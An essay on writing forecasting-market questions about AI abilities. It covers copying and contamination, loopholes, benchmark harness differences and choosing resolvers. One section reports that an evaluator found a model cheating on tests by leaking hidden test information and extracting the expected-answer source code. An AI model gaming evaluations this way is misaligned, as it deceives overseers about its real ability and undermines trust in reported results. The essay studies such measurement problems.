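### How authors have guarded against copying

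Contamination gives a system the right answer to a fixed task, but creative work has no fixed answer, so the question writer has to say how new the output must be. Pfau had to do this for the market on encyclopedia-worthy philosophy. He planned to give each of three judges with philosophy training summaries of four ideas, one from an AI and three from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. A judge would pass the AI if they ranked its idea third or better, and two passes would resolve the market YES.

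Without a rule on originality, copying would be an excellent strategy. If the AI returned an idea picked at random from the encyclopedia, it would be as good on average as the other three, and a judge would rank it above last place 75% of the time. Treating the judges as independent, the chance of at least two passes is

3 × 0.75² × 0.25 + 0.75³ ≈ 84%.

The judges couldn't be expected to notice a copied idea, because Pfau wanted judges who were unfamiliar with the ideas they would rank. The criteria required only that the AI's idea be at least as distinct from earlier ones as sections of the encyclopedia are from one another. If there was reasonable doubt about whether the idea was distinct enough, Pfau would run the test anyway.

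A trader asked what earlier work the judges would be shown if the AI output an encyclopedia article verbatim. Pfau answered that each summary would come with the most similar earlier work Pfau could find, meaning work from before publication for an encyclopedia idea and anything from before the model's output for the AI's idea. The judges would then see a copied article next to its original and could deny the AI credit for it. Pfau also confirmed that the market would resolve NO if the AI produced only ideas already available online or in the literature.

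This is a good answer, and fair to the AI, because it compares every idea with what existed when the idea appeared. But it relies on Pfau finding the source. An encyclopedia article is easy to find, but an argument from a forgotten 1974 journal article might look new to everyone involved. On December 14, 2025, about three weeks before Pfau's market was due to close, traders gave it a 16% chance of resolving YES.

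Other questions about philosophy leave the search to someone else. Manifold's *By the end of 2028 will AI be able to write* requires a leading philosophy journal to accept an "original article" by an AI, so the journal's referees decide what is original. The market's author doesn't have to search, but referees can miss a source too. Manifold's *Will AI create philosophy before 2030?* assumes that a truly new philosophy would attract public attention. Attention is poor evidence of novelty, because people may ignore a new idea or get excited about an old one.

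In a question about reading comprehension, a model could pass by repeating published interpretations. Manifold's *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* is based on Gary Marcus's prediction that AI would not be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters and conflicts. A trader objected that a chatbot trained on study guides and term papers could explain why Lady Macbeth washes her hands even if it didn't understand the play. The market's creator promised to test any model on a novel published after its training, with the full text in the prompt.

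That answers the objection well, since nobody can have written a study guide to a book that doesn't exist yet. But the promise appears only in the comments, so a trader who read just the description might think questions about *Macbeth* would count. Manifold's traders put the chance of YES at 96% in April 2025, and Metaculus' version of the question, *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions*, had already reached 99% in December 2024.

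Marcus and Brundage used a similar safeguard in a bet they made in December 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. For the reading task, the AI must understand new novels "without reading reviews", and the film task has a matching rule. A programming task excludes code that only combines existing libraries. But the tasks of writing Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays have no originality requirement. The judges have broad discretion and would surely reject a copy of an old prizewinner, but they have less guidance on a new book that borrows a prizewinner's plot.

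Mathematics contests provide new problems every year. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was based on predictions by the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and counted only an AI built before the contest. In early 2025, one trader argued that a new model's result on the 2024 problems should count if its developer could confirm that the model hadn't seen them. Another replied that this would break the rule about when the AI was built. Christiano agreed and said he would judge only on the 2025 contest. This avoided an argument about what was in the training data, but meant waiting several months. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* prevented the dispute by stating that a gold on the 2024 contest or an earlier one would not count.

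Metaculus chose a looser rule for a similar question. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, the AI must succeed on the olympiad that is most current at the time. The commenter thought this was meant to prevent contamination, but each contest remains the most current for a year, and its problems are public for almost all of that time. A model that finished training in May could have seen the previous July's solutions and still satisfy the rule. Requiring the developer to finish the model before the contest would prevent this.

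### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it prevents | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | Preparing outputs in advance | Forecasters can't inspect the prompts | A stored work may fit a secret prompt |
| Unusual combinations | Returning a whole stored work | The prompts differ from ordinary requests | The system adapts an existing work |
| Similarity search | Copying long passages | It needs a large collection of texts | It misses paraphrases and works outside the collection |
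| Material newer than the model | Remembering answers or commentary | Each new model may need new material | The system finds commentary online |
| Prior work shown to judges | Credit for old ideas | Experts must research every output | The experts miss the source |

Held-out prompts, the standard remedy for contamination, don't reduce the invented library's coverage. The library can meet a request for a detective novel without advance notice, so its coverage stays just over 60% however well the author guards the list. Secrecy matters more when someone could prepare a good output for each prompt in advance. Even then, the author should use each secret prompt only once, because the company that runs the system may keep a record of it.

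The easiest way to guard against retrieval is to prompt for unusual combinations. A question writer can make five lists of 20 options each, for things like the setting and the main character's job, and have a computer pick one option from each, which gives 3.2 million possible prompts. Somebody should discard the contradictory ones before the test.

However, a system could fail these unusual prompts and still satisfy most people who want a novel. The question writer can reduce this problem by testing broad and unusual prompts separately and requiring success on more than half of each. If each unusual prompt makes five demands, the library would pass nearly all the broad prompts but only about 3% of the unusual ones, so the question would resolve NO. A system that writes well would have a fair chance of passing both tests.

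A similarity search needs a limit on how much text may match. A limit on the longest matching passage is better than a percentage, which allows too much copying in long works. If the criteria allow 5% of a novel to be copied, an 80,000-word book can contain 4,000 copied words, more than GPT-4.1 reproduced of *Harry Potter*. Ahmed and colleagues used a minimum of 100 words to be sure of every case they reported, but note that exact matches of about 38 words are extraordinarily unlikely without memorisation. The criteria could rule out any unexplained match of 40 words or more, with exceptions for quotations and standard text such as copyright notices.

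The search can still miss an obvious copy. Ahmed and colleagues recovered 0% of *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, because no matching passage was long enough. Yet the model's text included a scene that anyone who has read the book would recognise, in which Ser Waymar, a character from the novel's opening, faces the Others in the snow with his sword raised. A search also has to include the source text. The researchers knew which book to check, but a resolver with an unfamiliar novel has to search everything it might have come from.

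Material newer than the model works best for questions about understanding, where the author can supply a new book or contest paper. For questions about writing, the author has to include something new in the prompt, such as an event from last week, but a system could insert that event into an old story. The resolver must also find out when the model's training data end and turn off web search, or the model may retrieve reviews of the new book.

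A test on a new book is still a poor one if the questions are too easy. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) tested models on claims about novels and found that they did much better when one sentence contained the answer than when they had to reason about the whole book. The best score in that study, 55.8% for GPT-4o, is long out of date, but a resolver today should still ask questions that can't be answered from a single page.

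Of these remedies, only showing prior work to judges deals with copied ideas as well as copied words. It also takes the most effort, because someone has to research every output. A question writer can shift some of this effort to the person who claims success. The *AI Philosophy Competition*, for instance, requires entrants to submit a report explaining how they produced each essay. Such a report can reveal that someone fed the system a source text, but not what the model remembered from training, because the entrant doesn't know that either.

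For a question about fiction, requiring an unusual combination of elements and searching for long matches with existing text would probably be enough, since together they rule out whole copies with little effort. Questions about new ideas also need a search of prior work and expert judges, because an old idea can be expressed in entirely new sentences.

### Borrowing, adaptation and pastiche

One could object that these rules hold AI to a standard that human authors don't meet. Shakespeare took the plot of *Romeo and Juliet* from an earlier poem, and most detective novels follow a pattern that earlier writers established. If a judge rejected every work with a recognisable source, almost no human novel would pass, and we would learn little about AI from a NO resolution.

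The objection is right about plots, genres and styles, but it doesn't justify accepting a copy of somebody else's book. A publisher who commissioned a novel and received a copy of *The Great Gatsby* would not consider the job done. The criteria can therefore require as much originality as readers normally expect from a competent human author in the same genre. Pfau took a similar view in the philosophy market, which required some novelty but not "mind-blowing innovativeness".

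Copyright law would give wrong answers if used to resolve a forecasting question, because the question is about what the system contributed, not whether anyone could sue. *Frankenstein* is out of copyright in the US, so a system could legally return the whole novel without having written anything. The law also sometimes permits verbatim copying for a new purpose such as parody, as Ahmed and colleagues point out. Copyright law is still useful for thinking about partial copying. As Cooper and colleagues explain, US law treats a work as derivative only if a significant part is "substantially similar" to the original, so a work can be derivative without containing the whole original.

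It seems best to let a system borrow whatever the prompt asks it to borrow, and to compare the rest of its output with the closest existing works. A ban on all borrowed characters would rule out Alexander's own example, a crossover of Star Trek and Star Wars. The test should exclude prompts that ask for an existing book by name.

Under this rule, pastiche should count. A new mystery in the style of Agatha Christie has its own plot and sentences, and the prompt specified the style. If the system took one of Christie's novels, renamed the detective and moved the murder to Lisbon, the result should not count, even if a similarity search found no long matching passages, because the puzzle and solution would still be Christie's and the prompt did not specify them.

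Whether an adaptation should count depends on which ability the question is about. The AI film of *The House on the Borderland* takes its story from a novel, but the images, voices and editing are new. It should count if the question is whether AI can make a film, because directors regularly work from novels, but not if the question is whether AI can invent a story. A question that requires both, as Alexander's arguably does, should specify whether the system may start from an existing plot when the prompt doesn't supply one.

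## Finding outcomes that fit the wording but not the intention

Copying is only one way a system can satisfy loose criteria without having the ability the question is about. A question can also resolve NO even though a system has the ability. A writer can catch many of these problems before a question opens by checking the draft for common faults and then looking for outcomes it would resolve incorrectly.

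### Common faults in a draft

The Parallel forecasting project's guide, *Best practices for question writing*, lists six faults, one of which is a badly chosen threshold. The table gives the other five, each with an example from the guide and one about generated works.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Example from the guide | Example about generated works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A term has several meanings | "AGI" | "An original novel" |
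| Underspecification | The criteria don't cover a possible case | Software transcribes speech better than people in some settings but worse in most | An AI writes better short stories than people but worse novels, and the question asks about "fiction" |
| Spurious resolution | An event satisfies the wording but not the intention | A battleship accidentally runs over a fishing boat, which settles a question about deadly incidents in the South China Sea | A book of sudoku puzzles settles a question about AI bestsellers |
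| Trivial pathway | Something other than the ability decides the outcome | Hardly anyone tries to build a superhuman Angry Birds player | Nobody commissions an AI opera in Esperanto |
| Incentive problem | A forecaster scores best by entering something she doesn't believe | Nobody can collect on a correct forecast that the world will end | A platform scores forecasts of when an AI will win a literary prize only if one wins |

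A writer can usually find an ambiguity by checking each word, but underspecification is harder to spot because the missing case isn't on the page. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for less than $100 by the end of 2021. One candidate was a company's test kitchen that at first gave its meat away. The price was below $100, but the bettors had not considered whether a free meal counts as a sale. They brought in an arbiter, who was still unsure of the ruling afterwards.

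Scoring rules can distort forecasts about the literary prize. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI wins the prize by 2030, a 30% chance that one first wins later and a 60% chance that none ever does. If the platform scores her only when an AI wins, the 60% doesn't affect her score. Her best entry for 2030 is then 25%, because 10 points of the 40% chance that an AI ever wins fall by that date. A reader who doesn't know about the scoring rule will think she gives an AI win by 2030 a 25% chance, two and a half times her actual estimate.

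Gil uses "misaligned" for a question with clear wording that misses what the asker cares about. The term covers both spurious resolutions and trivial pathways. Rereading the criteria won't reveal the mismatch, since every sentence may be clear. The writer has to compare the criteria with a separate statement of the intention, such as "I want to know whether an ordinary person can get a good novel out of an AI".

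With that statement at hand, the writer can try to invent one news story in which the question resolves YES but everyone who cared about it feels cheated, and another in which it resolves NO although everyone agrees that AI can do the task. If either story is easy to invent, the draft needs revision. Other people will think of stories the writer missed, and Gil notes that Polymarket has offered bounties of hundreds of dollars to anyone who finds a flaw in its criteria.

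### Loopholes that people use on purpose

People sometimes bring about an outcome because a prediction market will pay them for it. Gil quotes the trader Avraham Eisenberg on a Polymarket question about how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in one week. The count was the account's total at the end of the week minus its total at the start, so deleting old tweets lowered it. During a livestream, someone tipped the rapper a couple of hundred dollars and promised more if he deleted tweets, and he deleted many. According to Eisenberg, several people made more than $10,000, and at least one lost $15,000.

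A trader who buys 5,000 YES shares at 10 cents each pays $500 and receives $5,000 if the question resolves YES. She can spend anything less than $4,500 on making that happen and still profit. Question writers should therefore consider how much it would cost to trigger the cheapest loophole, as well as how likely it is to be triggered by accident. Traders have less motive to exploit a loophole when the market uses play money, but an AI developer may still do so for publicity.

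The easiest way to exploit a question about generated works is often to publish a selected sample. If the criteria accept "a published set of at least 20 outputs", a developer whose system succeeds on only 10% of prompts can run 200 prompts, publish the 20 or so good stories, and truthfully report that all the published stories are good. The question would then resolve YES. To prevent this, the question writer can require the tester to publish the prompts before running the system and to report every output.

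A staged demonstration can hide human work. A company might show a finished film and the one-sentence prompt that supposedly produced it, without mentioning that editors spent a month on the cuts. An outsider who watches the run would catch most hidden work of this kind, but would not notice if the developer had paid writers to answer each listed prompt and trained the system on the answers. Testing the system on prompts the developer has not seen would prevent that.

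These methods aren't always dishonest. Companies normally pick their best films for an advertisement. The mistake is writing criteria that let an advertisement count as a test.

### When the ability exists but the answer is NO

Question writers tend to worry more about a false YES than a false NO, perhaps because a false YES is more embarrassing. But each condition they add to prevent a false YES creates another way for the question to resolve NO for the wrong reason.

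The Angry Birds question asks when an AI without hardcoded knowledge will play the game better than any human. The game requires some understanding of how structures fall when a bird hits them, but *Best practices for question writing* points out that the yearly competition attracted little interest and that results had even got worse over the years. A forecaster therefore has to predict whether anyone with enough money and competence will try, which makes the date less informative about AI's grasp of physics.

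Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious attempt before the deadline, and an 80% chance that such an attempt succeeds. The probability of YES is then 16%. If a forecaster learns that the task is much harder than she thought and lowers the 80% to 60%, her forecast falls only to 12%. If she instead learns that a rich enthusiast has taken an interest and raises the 20% to 60%, her forecast rises to 48%. The forecast therefore reflects the chance of an attempt much more than the difficulty of the task. The writer could instead ask whether an attempt will succeed if someone makes one, and annul the question if nobody does.

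A question can resolve as NO for lack of official confirmation, as well as for lack of an attempt. Gil describes a contract on Tradesports, a betting exchange, about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the contract required the US Department of Defense to confirm that the missile had left North Korean airspace. The department declined because it considered such details a matter of national security. Tradesports resolved the contract as NO and said that traders have a duty to know the rules.

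Gil doesn't think this rule was obviously a mistake, since the department's reports normally track missile launches. He also notices that the forecasters suffered most of the harm. They had apparently assumed that the department would confirm a launch, so their forecasts were still useful to anyone who wanted to know about missiles. If they had foreseen that the department would say nothing, they would have kept their money, but the price would have been useless as a forecast of a launch.

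Conditions like these also affect what people can learn from a NO. Suppose there is an 80% chance that by the deadline some system can write a good novel for most prompts. If one can, there is a 50% chance that someone runs the required test, and then a 70% chance that the named organisation certifies the result. The probability of YES is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 28%.

If the question resolves NO, the probability that the ability exists is still

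(0.8 − 0.28)/(1 − 0.28) ≈ 72%.

A journalist who reports the NO as evidence that AI can't write novels will probably be wrong.

Some restrictive conditions are part of what the question's creator meant to ask. Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* concerned a puzzle benchmark with a cost limit. OpenAI's o3 passed 85% but cost far more to run than the limit allowed, and a trader argued that the question should resolve NO. That would be right if the creator wanted to know about affordable systems, but not if the limit was included only because the benchmark's leaderboard had it.

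The choice of competition can matter as much as the cost. Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* counted only the entry that won that year's top-score prize for a later version of the benchmark, and it resolved NO. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the benchmark, reported 24% for the winner and 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model it had verified. Both scores are below 50%, so the restriction didn't affect the outcome. With a threshold of 30%, the market would have resolved NO even though a commercial model had scored above the threshold.

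A writer can reduce the risk of a wrong NO by adding a second way for the question to resolve YES. One question about AI reaching 70% on a high-school mathematics exam also resolves YES if a council of experts judges it 95% likely that a competent laboratory could build such a model. This covers the case where nobody tries to build one, though it brings back human judgement.

### The 2025 mathematics olympiad

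In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each model scored 35 of 42 points, the threshold for a gold medal. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its own. Neither company had released its model to the public.

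Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* required that the AI "must win Gold" in the competition. Its creator had resolved the mathematics answer YES by July 22, although no AI received a medal and a strict reader could therefore have said that none had won gold.

The much larger Manifold market based on Christiano's and Yudkowsky's predictions, with about 2,900 traders, depended on whether either of them acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. It was at 45% on July 12. Christiano had explained in detail what he would accept. He expected companies to grade their own solutions and planned to accept their conclusions if they looked defensible, so OpenAI's lack of official grading was not an obstacle. The market evidently resolved YES, since one trader later reported a small profit from betting YES.

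Christiano's rules also barred a company from making a hundred attempts, each taking the full 4.5 hours that contestants get per day, and reporting the one that won gold, or from defining a hundred systems and choosing the winner afterwards. A company could divide its computers among a hundred approaches if an automated rule picked the answer. However, if a hundred companies each used their own computers for one attempt, a single success would satisfy the rules. If each had an independent 2% chance, the chance of at least one gold would be 87%, the same as for one company with a hundred attempts. This loophole was harmless in 2025, when few companies could try.

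Questions that required an open model resolved differently. The IMO Grand Challenge, an earlier proposal for an AI olympiad contest, called for developers to release their system as open source before the first day. Yudkowsky had called this requirement "the sort of foolish little real-world obstacle" that can stop a true claim from being judged true. Before the contest, a trader on Manifold noticed that the chance of gold was about 30% on real-money markets and 70% on Manifold. Another trader guessed that the real-money markets were about open-source AI.

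The title and first sentence of one such real-money market were only about whether "any AI" would get a gold medal in 2025, but its rules required confirmation from both the Grand Challenge and a separate mathematics prize for AI. By the end, its YES shares were trading at a tenth of a cent. The price mostly reflected what those two organisations would announce, so it would have badly misled anyone who took it as a forecast of AI's mathematical ability.

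Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) avoids that confusion by putting the open-source condition in its title. It correctly stayed open after the closed models' results, and forecasters then estimated that an open-source model would win gold in August 2026. Willison's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2* (November 2025) reported on an open-weight model whose developer claimed a gold-level score on the 2025 problems. A resolver would have to decide whether published weights are enough for "open source", whether to trust the developer's grading, and whether it matters that the problems had been public for four months.

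Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved NO on July 29. This fits the wording, because the creator had ruled out internal tools. But the creator's stated purpose was to limit how much information about the problems could reach the AI, and the creator wondered whether the question should have asked if an AI would produce its solutions on July 16 and 17, during the olympiad. A model that a company tests privately before the answers circulate may serve that purpose better than a public model that outsiders test later. In 2025, the public-access condition excluded the two best examples of such private tests.

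The creator had good reason to worry about late tests. A trader pointed to a paper in which researchers had apparently reached gold with an existing public model. The creator replied that they had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. He added that any model could solve all six problems if the prompt included the solutions and asked the model to repeat them. He offered to pay YES bettors twice their lost winnings if someone's exact prompting method also achieved gold, or close to it, on the 2026 problems with the same models. This is a sensible test for any prompting method that people develop after seeing the answers, though it takes another year.

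Manifold annulled its cash-prize version of the olympiad market because it decided the criteria were not good enough. Metaculus resolved qumeric's (2022) question on the informatics olympiad, *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, to February 3, 2025. That was months before that year's contest, so Metaculus presumably accepted a result on older problems, which Christiano had refused to do for mathematics.

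Even the undisputed YES may have been weak evidence of progress. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was far harder than anything an AI had solved. The same models might have missed gold if two problems had been that hard, or had a perfect score if none had been. Christiano had estimated that a system good at certain kinds of problems, but not at the hardest ones, could win gold in 10–20% of years. Whether a question about "gold" resolves YES therefore depends partly on which problems the organisers choose.

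### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Naming a benchmark doesn't remove these problems, because its rules may still allow different results. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI into unfamiliar games without instructions. The AI has to work out the controls and the goal, and it scores higher for using fewer actions.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, the software around a model during a test, such as its tools and memory. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer, which for Astra preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

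| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

"Will GPT-6 Astra score at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3?" would resolve NO with the Standard harness and YES with the Provider Adapter, as would any whole-number threshold from 63% to 99%. A threshold of 50% resolves YES with both if the best result counts, but a resolver who used only the medium setting would again get different answers from the two harnesses.

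This clause fixes the question: "Only a score published by ARC Prize for its Standard harness on the Semi-Private set counts, and the best score at any reasoning effort decides." The Semi-Private set is the set of games ARC Prize used to produce the scores above. A writer who cares about what customers can do should replace "Standard" with "Provider Adapter". ARC Prize recommends the Standard harness for comparing companies, while TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that any developer can use the features in OpenAI's adapter. Either choice is defensible, but forecasters need to know which one applies.

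Scores from different harnesses are not comparable. TNW admits that its early coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the harness matters.

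A trader anticipated the problem on a Manifold market about which laboratory would first reach 50%, noting that a simple harness had taken Claude Opus 4.6 to about 80% on the public games. The trader suggested using ARC Prize's leaderboard as the only source, because ARC Prize didn't plan to run specialised harnesses and, the trader thought, would have a good reason if that changed. ARC Prize now lists both kinds of result on the leaderboard, so a question that names only the leaderboard no longer specifies which kind counts.

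The scoring can change too. Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* had to switch to more generous scoring rules in April 2026 because ARC Prize had adopted them and the data for the old scores were not public. Companies also revise their own figures. According to TNW, OpenAI's launch post for Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. A question that relies on a company's page should specify the date and time at which the resolver will read it.

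"Better than humans" isn't a fixed standard either. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, and no score can be higher than that. But a trader on a Manifold market about above-human scores finished one game in 469 actions, against a human baseline of 577, and scored only 76.6% because a couple of levels took more actions than the baseline. Astra's best Standard score is below that result, and its best Provider Adapter score is above it. One game is a poor sample, but it shows why a question should state what score counts as "above human".

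### One model with three time horizons

METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

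A tester can count these attempts as successes or failures, or leave them out. One example is the question "Will METR estimate a 50% time horizon of at least 24 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol?"

| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | At least 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | NO |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | YES |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – | YES |

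The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals roughly a year and a half of progress.

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This suits a question about useful work, because a customer who asks for a program doesn't want one that merely fools the tests. But it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts seems fairer, but it leaves METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. The 270-hour estimate is the least credible measure of skill. METR believes, partly from other benchmarks, that the model is not far ahead of its competitors.

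The question writer could fix this by adding "METR's estimate must count cheating attempts as failures." The question would then resolve NO, but METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. A stricter writer might add "and METR must not describe the estimate as unreliable". If METR did describe it that way, the question would stay open until the deadline.

With this stricter clause, a 24-hour question could hardly resolve YES until METR built longer tasks, however good the models became. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite took 16 hours or more, which explains METR's doubts about estimates in that range. Forecasters would have to predict METR's work on its test suite, much as the Angry Birds forecasters had to predict who would enter the competition.

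A threshold of eight hours would give YES under all three ways of counting. But METR had already estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so there would have been little doubt about the answer. Gil calls a question "uncompelling" if forecasters don't find it interesting enough to work on, and a question that is safe from every dispute can easily be uncompelling.

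## Choosing who decides and settling disputes

Question writers can't foresee every outcome, so someone may have to rule on a case the criteria don't cover. The criteria can name that person or body in advance. For questions about the quality of generated works, the choice of resolver may matter more than the rest of the wording, because no definition completely settles whether a novel, for example, is good.

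| Resolver | Main cost | Likely bias | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author | Almost nothing | Their own bets and earlier opinions | Platform moderators, in exceptional cases |
| Platform staff | Staff time | A preference for questions that are quick to check | A request to the same staff |
| Expert panel | Many hours from people with little time | Opinions that the whole field shares | A second panel, if the criteria provide for one |
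| Blind raters | Payment for every judgement | Overlooked details | More raters |
| Published figure | Nothing, unless the source changes | The publisher's methods and interests | None, unless the criteria name a second source |
| Token holders | Bonds and several days' delay | Voters' own bets, and guesses about how others will vote | Usually none after the vote |
| Language model | Little per question | Too much trust in search results | A check by a human |

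### Authors and their stakes

A question's writer knows what they wanted to find out, but traders may have to guess. One Manifold market covers predictions from *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of AI development. A trader asked why the claim that "AIs can do everything taught by a CS degree" wasn't already true. The market's creator replied that it would count once there was "established consensus that AI can fully replace a junior software engineer". That is much stricter than passing the exams for a degree, since a junior engineer also has to deal with colleagues and old code. Anyone who had already bet on the basis of exams would have been using the wrong standard.

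An author can also judge generously. In April 2025, a Manifold author declared YES on another market about the same scenario, although the deadline was December 31. One reason was that OpenAI had launched Operator, an agent that can book flights and order groceries through a web browser. The launch was reasonable evidence because the scenario had predicted only "stumbling agents", but it didn't show how often the agent succeeded.

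Some question authors let an outsider decide. A Manifold market on whether web agents would "go mainstream" in 2025 was to resolve according to the verdict of Rob Toews, who had made the prediction in *Forbes*, even if the market's author disagreed with him. The author felt free to bet because they had no power over the result. Toews had a reason to be lenient, since he was grading his own prediction, but he judged it "Wrong" on the blog of Radical Ventures (2025). He acknowledged plenty of progress and mentioned Operator. Operator helped one author justify a YES, but it was not enough for Toews, mostly because "mainstream" is a higher standard than "stumbling".

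Authors can instead promise not to trade, as in Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* If no AI beat the community and no late test showed a failure, this market would resolve to its author's probability that one engineer could build a successful system from existing AI in four months. This covers the case where nobody runs the test, but traders then have to forecast one person's opinion. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* relies on opinion more openly. Next to benchmark scores, it lists the option "I will think that computer use has significantly improved since 2025", which traders put at 93% in June 2026.

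### An arbiter for "regularly"

People who bet privately have no moderators to turn to. In their 2016 cultured-meat bet, Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris left "sells", "regularly" and "restaurant" unclear. According to Gil, the arbiter had to make the terms more precise as well as settle the dispute.

In 2016, the bettors could have written "on at least 20 days in one month" without knowing which of them it would favour. By late 2021, they knew what the candidate restaurant was doing, so almost any definition of "regularly" would have favoured one of them. An arbiter was a good remedy by then, but it would have been easier to name one at the start and ask for definitions then.

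The same word caused trouble on Manifold's *Will AI agents be able to regularly code small features for us*. A trader dismissed one example as too minor to count and asked for two or three better ones, which should be easy to find if AI was writing such features regularly. Another trader pointed to a feature for deleting spam comments, for which an AI had changed about 200 lines in nine files. That is a good example of a small feature, but one example can't show that AI writes them regularly. The author could have required, say, that AI write at least half of the next 20 small features the team needed.

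### Rankings and votes

A published figure removes most of the resolver's discretion if the question writer specifies exactly how to read it. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024) used Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The resolver would read one named column at about 5 pm Eastern Time on November 14, 2025. If two companies tied for first, the one with the higher Arena Score would win. The ranking still depends on many visitors' subjective judgements, but the resolver doesn't have to make any.

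Manifold's *Until what date will an Google model hold the top position* used the same leaderboard and led to a dispute. Its terms mentioned both "≥ week" and "for the entire month prior". A Google model had regained first place on December 6, 2024, so by January 1 it had led for only 26 days. One trader, who had avoided betting on the January 1 answer so as not to appear biased, argued that it should still resolve YES because Google was still first at the leaderboard's next update, on January 5. The ranking was public, but it didn't settle whether to count by calendar dates or by leaderboard updates.

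When a dispute goes to a vote, the voters may have to decide what a word means. In 2025, Polymarket ran a market on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, would wear a suit before July. The rules required a photograph or video of him in one and relied on a consensus of credible reporting, but they didn't define "suit". In late June, he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers. Several news outlets called this a suit, but other observers disagreed. UMA token holders voted for NO, by which time traders had exchanged well over $100 million on the market.

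Token holders may also own shares in the market, which is hard to detect because blockchain accounts can be anonymous. Even voters without shares can have an incentive to vote against their own judgment. Hypothesis, a small forecasting platform, lets users resolve questions and gives each user a score called Faith, which rises when they agree with the majority. Suppose a voter thinks an AI film is high-quality but sees a 70% chance that most people will vote that it isn't. She protects her score by voting with the expected majority. This hardly matters when the answer is obvious, such as who won an election, because voters expect each other to choose the true answer, but a vote on whether a film is "high-quality" might only show which answer people expect to win.

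### The letter and the intention

Every resolver except a purely mechanical one has to decide how much weight to give the author's intention. If the resolver follows the wording alone, forecasters can predict the ruling without knowing the author, and the resolver has less room to favour anyone. However, people who consult the forecast usually care about the underlying event. Suppose a question asks whether Congress will pass H.R. 2280, a bill against buying guns on behalf of someone else. If Congress passes the same provisions in another bill, a literal resolver answers NO even though the policy has become law. Asking about "a bill such as H.R. 2280" avoids this, but someone then has to decide how similar the other bill must be.

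A sensible compromise is to follow the wording where it is clear and use the question writer's intention to choose between readings where it isn't. The main objection is that people disagree about which wording is clear. A sentence can seem plain to its writer and most forecasters while another forecaster sees two meanings in it. This rarely causes trouble in a small group of people who think alike, but on an exchange with thousands of traders, some will have bet on the second meaning.

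Suppose someone asks in 2000 whether an AI that learns only by playing against itself will reach superhuman strength at the board game Othello by 2020. By 2020, DeepMind's AlphaZero has mastered chess, shogi and Go this way, and its method would very plausibly work for Othello too, but nobody has tried it. A resolver who reads the question literally answers NO because no such Othello player exists, while one who follows the question's intention answers YES, assuming its author wanted to know what AI could learn without human examples.

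Under the compromise, the answer depends on the verb. "Will someone build" is clear, so the question resolves NO. "Will it be possible" could refer to the method or to a finished player, so the question resolves YES based on the intention behind it. Similarly, before the 2025 mathematics olympiad, a trader on Manifold thought Yudkowsky might still accept an AI's success after the contest, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the "technical capability" existing by the end of 2025.

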